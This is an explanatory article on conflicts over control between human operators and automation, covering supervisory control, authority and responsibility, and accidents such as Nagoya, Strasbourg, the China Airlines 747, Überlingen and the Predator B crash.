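# Conflicts over control between human operators and automation: unclear responsibility and mutual misunderstanding

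## Two controllers for one machine: the background

Conflicts over control occur when a human operator and an automatic system give opposing commands to the same machine. Automation here means any machine or program that carries out a function a person could perform, such as an autopilot holding an altitude. The operator usually works at a control station, such as a cockpit, a plant control room, or a ground console for an uncrewed aircraft. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where capable automation has been in service for decades and investigators publish detailed accident reports.

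Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 3,000 feet when its autopilot, set to a target of 5,000 feet, begins a climb. The pilot wants to descend and pushes the control column forward, which on this aircraft does not disconnect the autopilot. The nose drops a little, the autopilot's sensors detect the departure from the climb, and the autopilot applies more nose-up control. The pilot finds that the aircraft resists descending and pushes harder. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki draws this situation as two control loops around one aircraft. Each loop has its own goal, so the input from one is a disturbance for the other to cancel. Such a period of opposing commands is a contest for control. No equipment has failed, and the pilot and autopilot are both correcting errors as they should, but the harder they correct, the further the aircraft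 gets from normal flight.

### Supervisory control

Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of a flight. They mostly set goals and monitor while computers control the aircraft from moment to moment. This arrangement is called supervisory control, and the standard description of it comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan.

Sheridan's model, as Inagaki presents it, has four units. The human supervisor decides what to do. A human-interactive computer accepts the supervisor's instructions, displays the state of the system and gives advice or alerts. It sends commands to one or more task-interactive computers, each of which runs a feedback loop with its own sensors and actuators. The fourth unit is the controlled process, which here is the aircraft.

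In the example above, the target of 5,000 feet went through the human-interactive computer to the task-interactive computer that controls pitch. The pilot's push acted on the aircraft directly and reached the pitch computer only as an unexplained deviation from the climb. Inagaki suggests that this architecture may be why conflicts of intention go unresolved, because a task-interactive computer has only the information about the situation that relates to its current instruction and may lack information about the system as a whole.

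Sheridan also divides the supervisor's work into five phases. A crew plans the flight, teaches the computer by entering the information it needs for the task, monitors the automatic flight, intervenes in an emergency or when a planned task is complete, and learns from the experience. A conflict over control typically begins in the fourth phase, when the pilot intervenes while the earlier instruction is still in force. Designers cannot eliminate that phase because they cannot foresee every event in a system's working life. Inagaki considers this the most obvious reason that these systems are only semi-autonomous and still need people on site.

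Monitoring also requires different abilities from flying by hand. In older cockpits, pilots relied mainly on manual skill, with some rule-following and a little reasoning from knowledge. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021) reports that automation reversed those proportions, and that it lowered physical workload while raising mental workload. Pilots therefore need to understand the automation to intervene well. *Human control of AI systems* similarly warns that, in supervisory control of AI, a change of context can disrupt the established division of tasks.

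### Sharing, trading and levels of automation

Designers traditionally made a permanent division of work between people and automation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses two navigation functions to explain why a fixed division is impractical on a flight deck. Lateral navigation keeps the aircraft on its horizontal route, and vertical navigation manages its climb and descent. Pilots usually perform both during takeoff. In the climb they may keep the lateral function and leave the vertical one to automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and for the descent or landing they may take back either one. This is called trading of control, in which the person and the automation take turns and only one of them performs a function at any moment.

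In shared control, the person and the computer act on the same function at the same time. Some aircraft allow a "supervisory override", in which the pilot adds force to the controls because the autopilot's maneuver seems unsatisfactory. Inagaki classes this as extension, since the person extends what the computer can do. Sharing may also reduce a person's effort, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to a car's steering, or split a function into complementary parts.

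A supervisory override and the contest in the opening example can be the same physical act: a pilot applies force to the column while the autopilot controls pitch. They differ in whether the pilot and the autopilot have the same goal, which cannot be determined from the force on the column. The same situation can arise from a failed trade, when the pilot believes that the push has taken over the function but the autopilot is still engaged.

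A level of automation describes how much a computer may do without the human operator. Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the idea in 1978, and the usual scale has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Shortens the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
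| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterward |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

Up to level 5, the computer acts on the machine only with the person's consent. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects, and from level 7 upward the person has no chance to object beforehand. A single device can operate at several levels, because designers can automate information gathering, analysis, the choice of an action and the action itself to different degrees. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns airline crews of a possible mid-air collision, detects and assesses nearby aircraft automatically but only recommends a climb or descent, which the pilot has to fly. Inagaki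 places that recommendation at level 4.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, criticize such scales because they lack rules for switching levels and do not allow roles to change within a level. Sheridan's scale also cannot describe a contest in which a pilot and an autopilot are both moving the tail surfaces, because every level assigns the action to either the person or the computer.

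### Authority and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide and to have one's command take effect. Whoever has responsibility for a function is expected to perform it and to answer for the result. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) gives the example of an autopilot in vertical speed mode, which has authority over the aircraft's control surfaces until the crew disconnect it and take over. The crew remain answerable for the flight throughout.

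Tessier and Dehais define authority as a relation between two agents and a resource, such as a control surface. Agent X has authority over the resource with respect to agent Y if X can control it to Y's detriment. This authority comes in three strengths:

- **Access:** X can use the resource to achieve a goal, but has to wait if Y is using it.
- **Pre-emptability:** X can take the resource from Y whenever X needs it.
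- **Control guarantee:** once X controls the resource, Y cannot take it away.

When one agent gains authority over a resource, the other loses it. If both agents have only access, each waits for the other to release the resource, which Tessier and Dehais call cooperation. If both have pre-emptability, they can take the resource from each other indefinitely. They call this competition and consider it inefficient or even dangerous. The definition is useful because it shows how the rules of the system can create a hazard before anyone makes a mistake.

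Authority may pass between operator and automation as planned or unexpectedly. Mercier and colleagues mention operators who take over because they have detected a failure, and automation that takes over because the operator's action would breach a limit or because communication has failed. They also describe a case in which nobody has authority because the autopilot has disconnected itself and the crew, unaware of this, are not flying. Uncertainty about who is flying can lead either to this situation or to a contest between two controllers.

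Responsibility is also divided. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, meaning the duties an operator is accountable for, from causal responsibility, which depends on how much the operator's actions influence the outcome. An operator with a role but too little authority to control the process is in a "responsibility-authority double bind". The pilot in the opening example is close to that position, being accountable for the flight path but controlling only part of what determines it.

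Berberian and colleagues found in a flight simulator that people's sense of control declined as the level of automation rose, a result that *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes as pioneering. This sense can differ from actual control, since a pilot can feel in control of an aircraft that the autopilot is flying.

### The flight deck

The first autopilots used gyroscopes to hold an aircraft's attitude, its orientation in the air. When the aircraft strayed, they moved the control surfaces to bring it back. Inagaki (2008), in *Improvement of Safety Through Automation*, calls this inner-loop control. In the 1950s, electronics added an outer loop, which let an autopilot use signals from ground radio stations to follow a path relative to an airport and descend toward a runway at a constant angle. Modern airliners also have an autothrottle, which adjusts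 engine thrust to hold a chosen speed or thrust setting.

Both systems work in modes, which are settings that determine the automation's goal and how it responds to inputs. In altitude hold, the autopilot keeps the aircraft level. In go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing, it pitches the aircraft up into a climb while the autothrottle adds thrust. The same input can have very different effects in different modes. On the Airbus A320, pilots use one selector knob to enter a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed, and a push button switches between the two. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a three-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute, so a pilot who means three degrees but enters 3,000 feet per minute commands a descent nearly four times as fast.

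Crews select modes on a panel below the windshield, called the mode control panel or, on Airbus aircraft, the Flight Control Unit. A row of short labels at the top of each pilot's main display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active. Some modes change without a new command. As a climbing aircraft approaches its selected altitude, the autopilot calculates where to begin leveling off and switches to a mode for capturing that altitude. A crew that overlooks the new label may experience an automation surprise, an action or failure to act by the automation that the operator did not expect. *User Centered Design (VII)* explains that operators in such cases may not understand what the system is doing or why it changed modes.

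Two surfaces on the tail control pitch, the up-or-down angle of the nose. The elevator is a hinged flap along the rear edge of the horizontal tail and responds quickly to the control column. The trimmable stabilizer is the main part of the horizontal tail. A motor usually pivots the whole surface slowly, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep a steady force on the column. For instance, lift increases with speed, so a pilot who accelerates has to push on the column to stay level until a small change in the stabilizer's angle makes the push unnecessary.

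An autopilot can use the stabilizer in the same way. If a pilot holds the elevator nose-down against an engaged autopilot, the autopilot may keep moving the stabilizer nose-up. The stabilizer is the larger surface, and because it stays where the motor left it, it continues to push the nose up after the pilot stops pushing and the autopilot disconnects.

### Moray and Inagaki's explanation

Neville Moray was a psychologist who became known for research on attention and later studied how operators supervise and trust machines. Inagaki worked on human-machine systems at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. His laboratory's page on trust and overtrust in automation, *自動化システムに対する信頼と過信*, lists eight works they co-wrote from 1997 to 2001. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) examined whether people would trust automation that can take over decisions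 when time is short. The list also includes "Laboratory studies of trust between humans and machines in automated systems" (1999) and "Attention and complacency". In the latter, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki objected that calling behavior complacent blames the operator.

In the explanation associated with the two researchers, control conflicts have two causes. The control station does not show clearly who is responsible for what, and the operator and the automation have faulty models of each other's abilities and intentions. "Model" is meant broadly here, as the operator's is a set of beliefs about the automation, while the automation's may be only the assumptions its designers made about the operator.

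Judging by their titles, the joint papers deal mainly with trust, attention and authority. Both parts of the explanation appear in Inagaki's solo work. In 2003 Inagaki argued that when designers automate everything they can, or whatever is cheapest to automate, the resulting division of work can be hard for operators to understand, and they may not know whether a given function is their job or the automation's. In 2005 Inagaki added that pilots have trouble building mental models of automation whose functions depend on context, so they find it hard to keep track of its mode and intention.

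Tessier and Dehais also describe misunderstanding on both sides. They consider the operator's knowledge of the machine likely to be wrong, and they observe that the machine seldom has any model of the operator, whom designers often treat as an infallible last resort. But they attribute conflicts to slightly different causes: a plan that is no longer being followed, the operator's faulty awareness of the situation, or both.

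Unclear responsibility and faulty models can occur separately. One pilot may misread the display and believe that the autopilot is off, while another may read the mode correctly but misjudge how the autopilot will respond to a push on the column. According to Inagaki, the pilot in the 1994 Nagoya accident knew that the autopilot was in go-around mode but did not follow the procedure for canceling that mode, so a clearer mode label alone might not have helped.

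Some conflicts may arise without either kind of misunderstanding. Inagaki, drawing on the recollections of the engineer William Rouse, describes a project for the US Air Force in which University of Illinois researchers applied artificial intelligence to cockpit automation. The project began to produce results in 1974. The researchers came across situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two were incompatible. Clear displays and accurate models would reveal such a disagreement sooner, but they would not settle whose command should take effect.

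## How a control station can leave responsibility unclear

Operators learn who is responsible for a function from their training, manuals, displays and controls. Any of these can mislead them, and the confusion can begin well before anyone gives an opposing command.

### Work divided by cost or convenience

Designers have traditionally divided work between people and machines in one of three ways, which Inagaki takes from William Rouse. Under comparison allocation, they give each function to whichever performs it better, often using a list of human and machine strengths that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. Under leftover allocation, they automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. Under economic allocation, they give a function to people if automating it would cost more than hiring an operator.

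Leftover and economic allocation can produce a set of duties that seem to the operator to have little in common. A pilot cannot tell from the nature of a task whether the automation performs it, and so has to memorize the division of tasks and recall it under pressure. Inagaki presents this confusion over duties as a likely consequence of the design method, not as a measured effect. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave behind the tasks they cannot work out how to automate (cited in Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024, *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*).

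A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how a task left to the crew can go undone. The pilots of a Boeing 757 had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, to descend. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they immediately began an escape maneuver but did not retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the accident, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. The case fits the explanation only loosely, because Inagaki does not say that cost or convenience determined the design, and the pilots may have known that retraction was their job and forgotten it.

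Operators can also respond to an awkward division of work by not using the automation. Swedish train traffic controllers have optional functions that set several track switches in sequence, but Lundberg and colleagues report that controllers mostly leave these functions off because they interfere with the controllers' planning. The controllers then do more of the work by hand, but they know who is responsible for it.

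### Mode changes that crews overlook

Operators may understand how work is divided at the start of a task but not notice when the division changes. In the most serious case, described earlier, an autopilot disconnects itself and the crew do not realize that nobody is flying. A change of mode can have a similar effect while the autopilot stays engaged, because different modes protect the aircraft against different things.

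Inagaki describes an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994 during a test of how the autopilot handled an engine failure. The pilots engaged the autopilot six seconds after takeoff, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet. With both engines running, the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, and the autopilot used that rate to calculate how to level off smoothly. Eight seconds after takeoff, the crew reduced the left engine to idle to simulate the failure. At the same moment, the autopilot switched to altitude acquisition mode, and the pilots did not notice.

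On one engine, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the climb rate it had already calculated, and this mode had no pitch limit. The nose reached 31.6 degrees above the horizon before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to recover. In effect, the mode change had made the crew the only safeguard against excessive pitch. They could see that something was wrong, but they did not know what the autopilot was doing or why.

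In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens investigated how common such oversights are. They tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, which included events that made the automation difficult to follow. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They frequently failed to check the modes they had selected, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Some pilots looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the aircraft's behavior, so putting the label where pilots will look at it solves only part of the problem.

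Similar lapses occur in traffic control rooms. Lundberg and colleagues worked with operators in air, sea and rail traffic control to model one demanding episode from each field. They note that an operator may miss signs of a problem that are visible on a display, while the automation is not sensitive enough to raise an alert. They consider such lapses rare, and their method shows how one can develop but not how often.

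### Automation that compensates silently

In some cases the mode never changes, and the automation works so smoothly that the crew do not see how close it is to failing. This happened on February 19, 1985, to a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

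The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. Light turbulence made its speed vary, and an automatic system moved the throttles to compensate. At about 10:11, the system increased thrust after a reduction, and the outer engine on the right wing failed to respond properly. That engine stopped producing power about a minute and a half later. Thrust from the other three engines then tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right.

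The autopilot countered the roll by turning the control wheel to the left. It could turn the wheel no more than about 23 degrees, and it could not control the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. As the aircraft slowed, it needed more and more left wheel to stay level.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
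| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Boeing's training manual required the pilot, after an engine failure on autopilot, to add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centered. Responsibility for keeping the aircraft straight was therefore split between the autopilot, which controlled the wheel, and the captain, who controlled the rudder. The captain made no rudder correction before losing control, but the autopilot's corrections made it look as if the whole task was being handled.

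Meanwhile the captain was watching the airspeed. The autopilot's left-wing-down correction made the aircraft slip sideways, and the added drag slowed it further. The captain lowered the nose with a small wheel on the autopilot panel, then disconnected the autopilot to lower it faster. Within four seconds the control wheel had returned to center, which removed what remained of the correction. The aircraft rolled through a full circle, pitched down to almost 70 degrees and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and the horizon was visible again. Two people were seriously injured.

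The NTSB listed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Inagaki puts more emphasis on the automation, which did not show the pilots how much control input it was applying.

The timeline supports both readings, for different parts of the flight. Until 10:13:58, the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's bank and pitch, showed a slight left bank or level wings, and the heading had changed by only about four degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble was the control wheel, which pilots did not normally include in their scan. But for the next 52 seconds, the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator, showed an increasing bank to the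 right. The captain did not notice the bank until after disconnecting the autopilot. Silent compensation explains why the captain was unprepared, but not the inattention during those 52 seconds.

The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two earlier flights, and those crews restarted it lower down and continued without further incident. The NTSB took this as evidence that the crew had enough time to respond. The pilot and autopilot never gave opposing commands. The accident was a badly timed transfer of control, in which the captain took over without knowing what the autopilot had been counteracting.

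### Two instructions with no agreed priority

The 747 crew lacked information about what the automation was doing. The crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 that collided with a Boeing 757 near Überlingen, Germany, had received two clear but contradictory instructions, one from an air traffic controller and the other from TCAS, the collision avoidance system.

TCAS gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft. If the danger increases, a resolution advisory directs them to climb or descend, and they should begin within five seconds. When both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. This coordination protects them only if neither crew does the opposite of its advisory.

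On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet under the control of a center in Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations and had been busy with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach Zurich by phone.

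According to the official account by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), both crews received a traffic advisory at 21:34:42. Seven seconds later the controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet quickly because of crossing traffic. The message took almost eight seconds. At 21:34:56, as the pilot pushed the control column forward, TCAS issued a climb advisory in the Tupolev and a descent advisory in the Boeing.

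The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in the right-hand seat replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller, who had received no acknowledgment, repeated his instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. At 21:35:24, TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster. Eight seconds later the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

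The controller could not know that TCAS was directing the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, while the controller was busy at the other workstation. The BFU later recommended that aircraft transmit resolution advisories to the ground automatically.

The written rules gave the Tupolev's crew grounds to follow either the controller or TCAS. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration, quotes a passage in the Tupolev's flight manual that treated air traffic control instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one. But the BFU found that the operating instructions also prohibited maneuvers contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control in one place and required pilots to follow it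 against a controller's instructions in another. Russia's right-of-way rule also agreed with the controller, because it required a pilot who saw traffic on the left at the same altitude to descend.

The Boeing's crew had more consistent instructions. Their operations manual required an immediate response to an advisory and warned them never to maneuver opposite to it. They had also practiced TCAS maneuvers in a simulator, while the Tupolev's crew had passed a theoretical course and practiced only in a parked aircraft.

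It was unclear on paper who commanded the Tupolev. The airline's documents listed the pilot in the left-hand seat as pilot in command, whereas the aviation ministry's listed the instructor. The BFU judged that it was the instructor. The cockpit recording does not suggest that the two pilots argued over command, so this discrepancy probably mattered less than the conflict over TCAS.

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It listed incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS regulations and procedures among the systemic causes. The FAA reports the investigators' view that each crew followed its own training. In *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, Guy André Boy (2020) interprets the introduction of TCAS more broadly as a shift of authority from the ground to the aircraft and from people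 to machines. At Überlingen, only one of the crews had learned to act on that shift.

A similar event in Japan makes it harder to blame one airline or country. On January 31, 2001, a controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The crew obeyed and kept descending even after TCAS directed them to climb. Meanwhile, a DC-10 was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The pilots could see each other's planes and avoided a collision, but the 747's last abrupt dive seriously injured nine people. Japan made its recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

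Within weeks, European authorities told pilots in bulletins to follow resolution advisories. In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to give those advisories priority over air traffic control instructions. ICAO's council adopted changes to its procedures on March 13, 2003, effective November 27. The new wording stressed following an advisory and not maneuvering in the opposite direction. ICAO also added a standard for what airlines' operations manuals had to contain about collision avoidance, which addressed the problem of contradictory documents.

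Sea traffic has a simpler arrangement because the master on board clearly makes the decisions, although the master may still get bad advice. Lundberg and colleagues explain that vessel traffic services in ports and difficult waters only inform and advise ships, and the master remains responsible for safe navigation.

### Controls that change function

An operator at a remote control station cannot feel the aircraft move or hear its engine, and what a lever does may depend on context. On April 25, 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot transferred control from one console to another. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft. The pilot worked for its manufacturer, General Atomics, and was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield. The aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody.

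The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent at the second operated the camera. Each console had a condition lever, and its function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes the two sets of functions:

| Lever position | On a console that is flying the aircraft | On the second console when it is operating the camera |
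|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually kept the lever in the middle. When the first console froze during the flight, the pilot switched control to the second without consulting the checklist, which required the pilot to match the lever positions first. When control switched, the lever position that had held the camera's iris steady became a command to shut off the fuel.

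The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. The second console's main display was not showing flight information, because the camera operator didn't need it. Another screen listed engine faults among many other warnings, in no order of urgency, and the station used the same tone for every fault. The pilot could not easily tell whether the second console had frozen too. Flight data showed that the second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine.

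The pilot instead started the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft flies a preset route on its own until the operator restores the data link. With the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers. It followed the route while gliding down, and terrain eventually blocked the remaining radio link. The automation could steer the aircraft but could not reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine, and the pilot, who was responsible for both, could no longer send it commands.

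The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's failure to use the checklist and to the absence of a flight instructor, who had to be present for this pilot to fly the Predator B. It also cited repeated, unresolved console freezes, inadequate maintenance procedures and weak oversight by the agency. Using the checklist would have prevented the crash, but the pilot's omission was not unique. In July 2004, a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard lost its engine after a switch between operating positions cut off the fuel, and its crew restarted it. A change proposed after the Nogales crash would block any transfer between consoles while their levers were in different positions, but the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it when it wrote to the agency in October 2007.

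The investigation also found confusion about who was to do what. Pilots did not know the first part of the path the aircraft would take after losing its link. One pilot had entered an altitude for the lost-link route before takeoff but did not update it when the aircraft moved into an area that required a higher one. The pilot did not know that the aircraft could then descend below its permitted airspace. On the night of the crash, neither the pilot nor air traffic control declared an emergency, and the pilot did not tell controllers that the aircraft had left the protected altitude band. The NTSB concluded that the agency and air traffic control had not planned who would be responsible for what in an emergency.

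### One operator and six ships

In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) tested a shore control center for uncrewed cargo ships, where operators step in only occasionally. The trials were part of a European Union project called MUNIN and used simulated ships. Each operator was responsible for monitoring six ships and could call on a captain or an engineer through a supervisor.

The operator had a dashboard for each ship, with nine panels covering subjects such as sailing. A panel was green when all was well, yellow when something needed attention and red when the operator had to act. The researchers had anticipated confusion over control, so a separate display showed whether the ship was sailing autonomously, under remote control, in a fail-safe mode or under manual control.

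Four experienced ship's officers and one engineer took part over two days. The scenarios covered two engine problems, a collision risk, heavy weather and a precise maneuver to bring a crew on board. The researchers filmed the participants, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them after each scenario.

One operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks at once. Others found that alarms came too late or did not show how fast a situation was worsening. Participants also lacked the physical cues of being on a ship, such as the feel of the waves and the sound of the engines, and asked for cameras and audio to check what the screens showed.

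Responsibility became unclear among the people in the center, even though the display showed the ship's mode. In an engine failure, the operator soon recognized that the problem needed an engineer and asked for one. In the collision scenario, the operator expected to resolve the problem alone and later admitted to calling the captain too late. No rule specified when an operator had to ask for help. The captain was supposed to make the final decision but had not been following the ship. With time running out, the captain had to piece together the situation from the operator's account and the shared screens. Man and colleagues considered the captain the weakest link in the team's understanding of events, and they questioned where the operator's duties should end and the captain's begin.

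These findings come from five people, with one operator in each scenario, so the late call to the captain was one person's decision on one occasion. Some of the software was unfinished, the participants had only a few hours of preparation, and a member of the project team played the supervisor. The trials cannot show how often shore operators would delay a call for help, or whether the mode display prevented any confusion. They do show that the operator had no rule for when the decision became the captain's. A better display alone would not fix this, because the operator could already see that the ship was in danger.

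## How operator and automation misjudge each other

An operator can read a display correctly and still be wrong about what the automation will do next. Designers can also be wrong about operators, because they must decide in advance how quickly a pilot will respond to a warning or what a push on the control column means. The operator's beliefs and the designers' assumptions form the mutual model. Operators revise their beliefs with experience, sometimes too much, while the assumptions in most automation stay fixed until someone changes the design.

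### Knowing the mode and knowing how it works

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray identified four bases for trust in a machine. Foundation is the assumption of a natural and social order that makes all other trust possible. Performance is the expectation that the machine will behave consistently and well. Process is an understanding of what governs its behavior, and purpose concerns the motives behind it. Inagaki argues that foundation and purpose seldom cause trouble because operators generally accept the designers' reasons for building the system. Performance and process are harder to judge when the automation's behavior depends on context.

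An automatic system may respond differently to two conditions that are almost alike. If the operator thinks one has occurred and the system has detected the other, the response will make no sense to the operator, even though the system is working as designed. Inagaki cites incidents, accidents and research by Nadine Sarter and David Woods as evidence that even well-trained pilots may not understand what the automation is doing or is about to do.

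On January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg, France. The pilot wanted the autopilot to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered the value with the selector knob, but had not correctly used the push button to choose the angle mode. The autopilot therefore began descending at 3,300 feet per minute. According to Inagaki, the crew did not notice until the last second that they were descending much faster than they intended.

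At a ground speed of 150 knots, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute follows a path of about 12 degrees, far steeper than the 3.3 degrees the pilot wanted. The two commands would produce the same path only at more than 500 knots, far above any approach speed.

Inagaki writes that the pilot and the computer had "similar" but different intentions in the Strasbourg accident, whereas their intentions were opposed in the Nagoya accident. The similarity helps explain why the error at Strasbourg lasted. Both were taking the aircraft down toward the airport, so the pilot had no reason to push or pull against the autopilot and felt no resistance. The instruments did show the steep descent, and Inagaki believes that reading them carefully would have revealed it.

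In the 1994 Toulouse test flight described earlier, the crew intended to climb to 2,000 feet and level off, and the autopilot was set to do the same. But after the crew reduced one engine to idle, the autopilot kept commanding a climb rate that needed both. Raising the nose further could increase the climb rate only briefly, by using up airspeed.

The Strasbourg crew did not know which mode was active. A glance at it would probably have been enough to alert them, because a pilot who saw that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode would have known what 3,300 meant. Checking the mode might not have been enough at Toulouse. The crew would have seen that the autopilot was capturing the selected altitude, which was what they wanted. To foresee the danger, they also had to know that this mode would keep following a climb rate calculated earlier and that it had no pitch limit.

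### Which car is the system following?

Designers can list many of these mismatches before they build anything. Inagaki shows this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. If another car cuts in between them, the driver needs to know whether the system has detected it or is still measuring the distance to the original car.

Inagaki labels each situation with a pair (X, Y), where X is the car the system is following and Y is the car the driver thinks it is following. A dash means the system has no target, which can happen on a sharp bend or when the car ahead changes lanes. Inagaki explains how (A, C) and (C, C) can end in a collision and notes that the other mismatched pairs can too. The table's other explanations apply the same reasoning.

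| Pair | What the driver expects | How a collision can happen |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | The system will not slow down for C | The driver has to brake, but does so too late |
| (A, C) | The system will slow down for C | The system does not respond to C, and the driver waits for it to brake |
| (C, A) | The system will keep its distance from A | The system slows down for C, and the surprised driver presses the accelerator |
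| (C, C) | The system will slow down for C | C has cut in too abruptly or too close for the system to avoid it |
| (–, A) | The system will keep its distance from A | The system does not respond to A, and the driver waits for it to brake |
| (–, C) | The system will slow down for C | The system does not respond to C, and the driver waits for it to brake |

Drivers may also believe that the system has lost its target. That belief is less dangerous even when it is false, because it gives them a reason to brake.

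Only (C, A) looks like the start of a conflict over control, with the system slowing the car while the driver tries to speed up. In (A, C), (–, A) and (–, C), neither brakes, the driver because the system seems to be handling it and the system because it has not detected the hazard. A faulty model can therefore leave a function unperformed, just as unclear responsibility can.

Inagaki suggests analyzing each pair with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The pair (A, C) occurs only if the sensor stays on A and the driver believes that it has switched to C, so an AND gate joins these two conditions. Any of several causes could lead to the driver's belief, such as distraction or too much reliance on the system, so an OR gate joins those. Designers keep breaking down the causes until they reach basic events that they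 cannot usefully divide, and then look for ways to prevent each one.

The obvious remedy for (A, C), a display that shows which car the system has detected, would not correct a driver's mistaken belief about how hard the system can brake. In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (2005), Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh consider a cruise control that brakes at no more than 0.2 g, or one-fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. From 100 kilometers per hour, a car braking at 0.2 g stops in about 197 meters, and a car ahead braking at 0.4 g stops in about 98 meters. Without help from the driver, the following car would have to start almost 100 meters behind to avoid a collision. Even with the display, a driver who overestimates the system's braking could expect it to stop in time from a shorter distance.

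### Trust, self-confidence and the decision to take over

Drivers and pilots rarely know automation well enough to work out its limits, so they also depend on trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behavior. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

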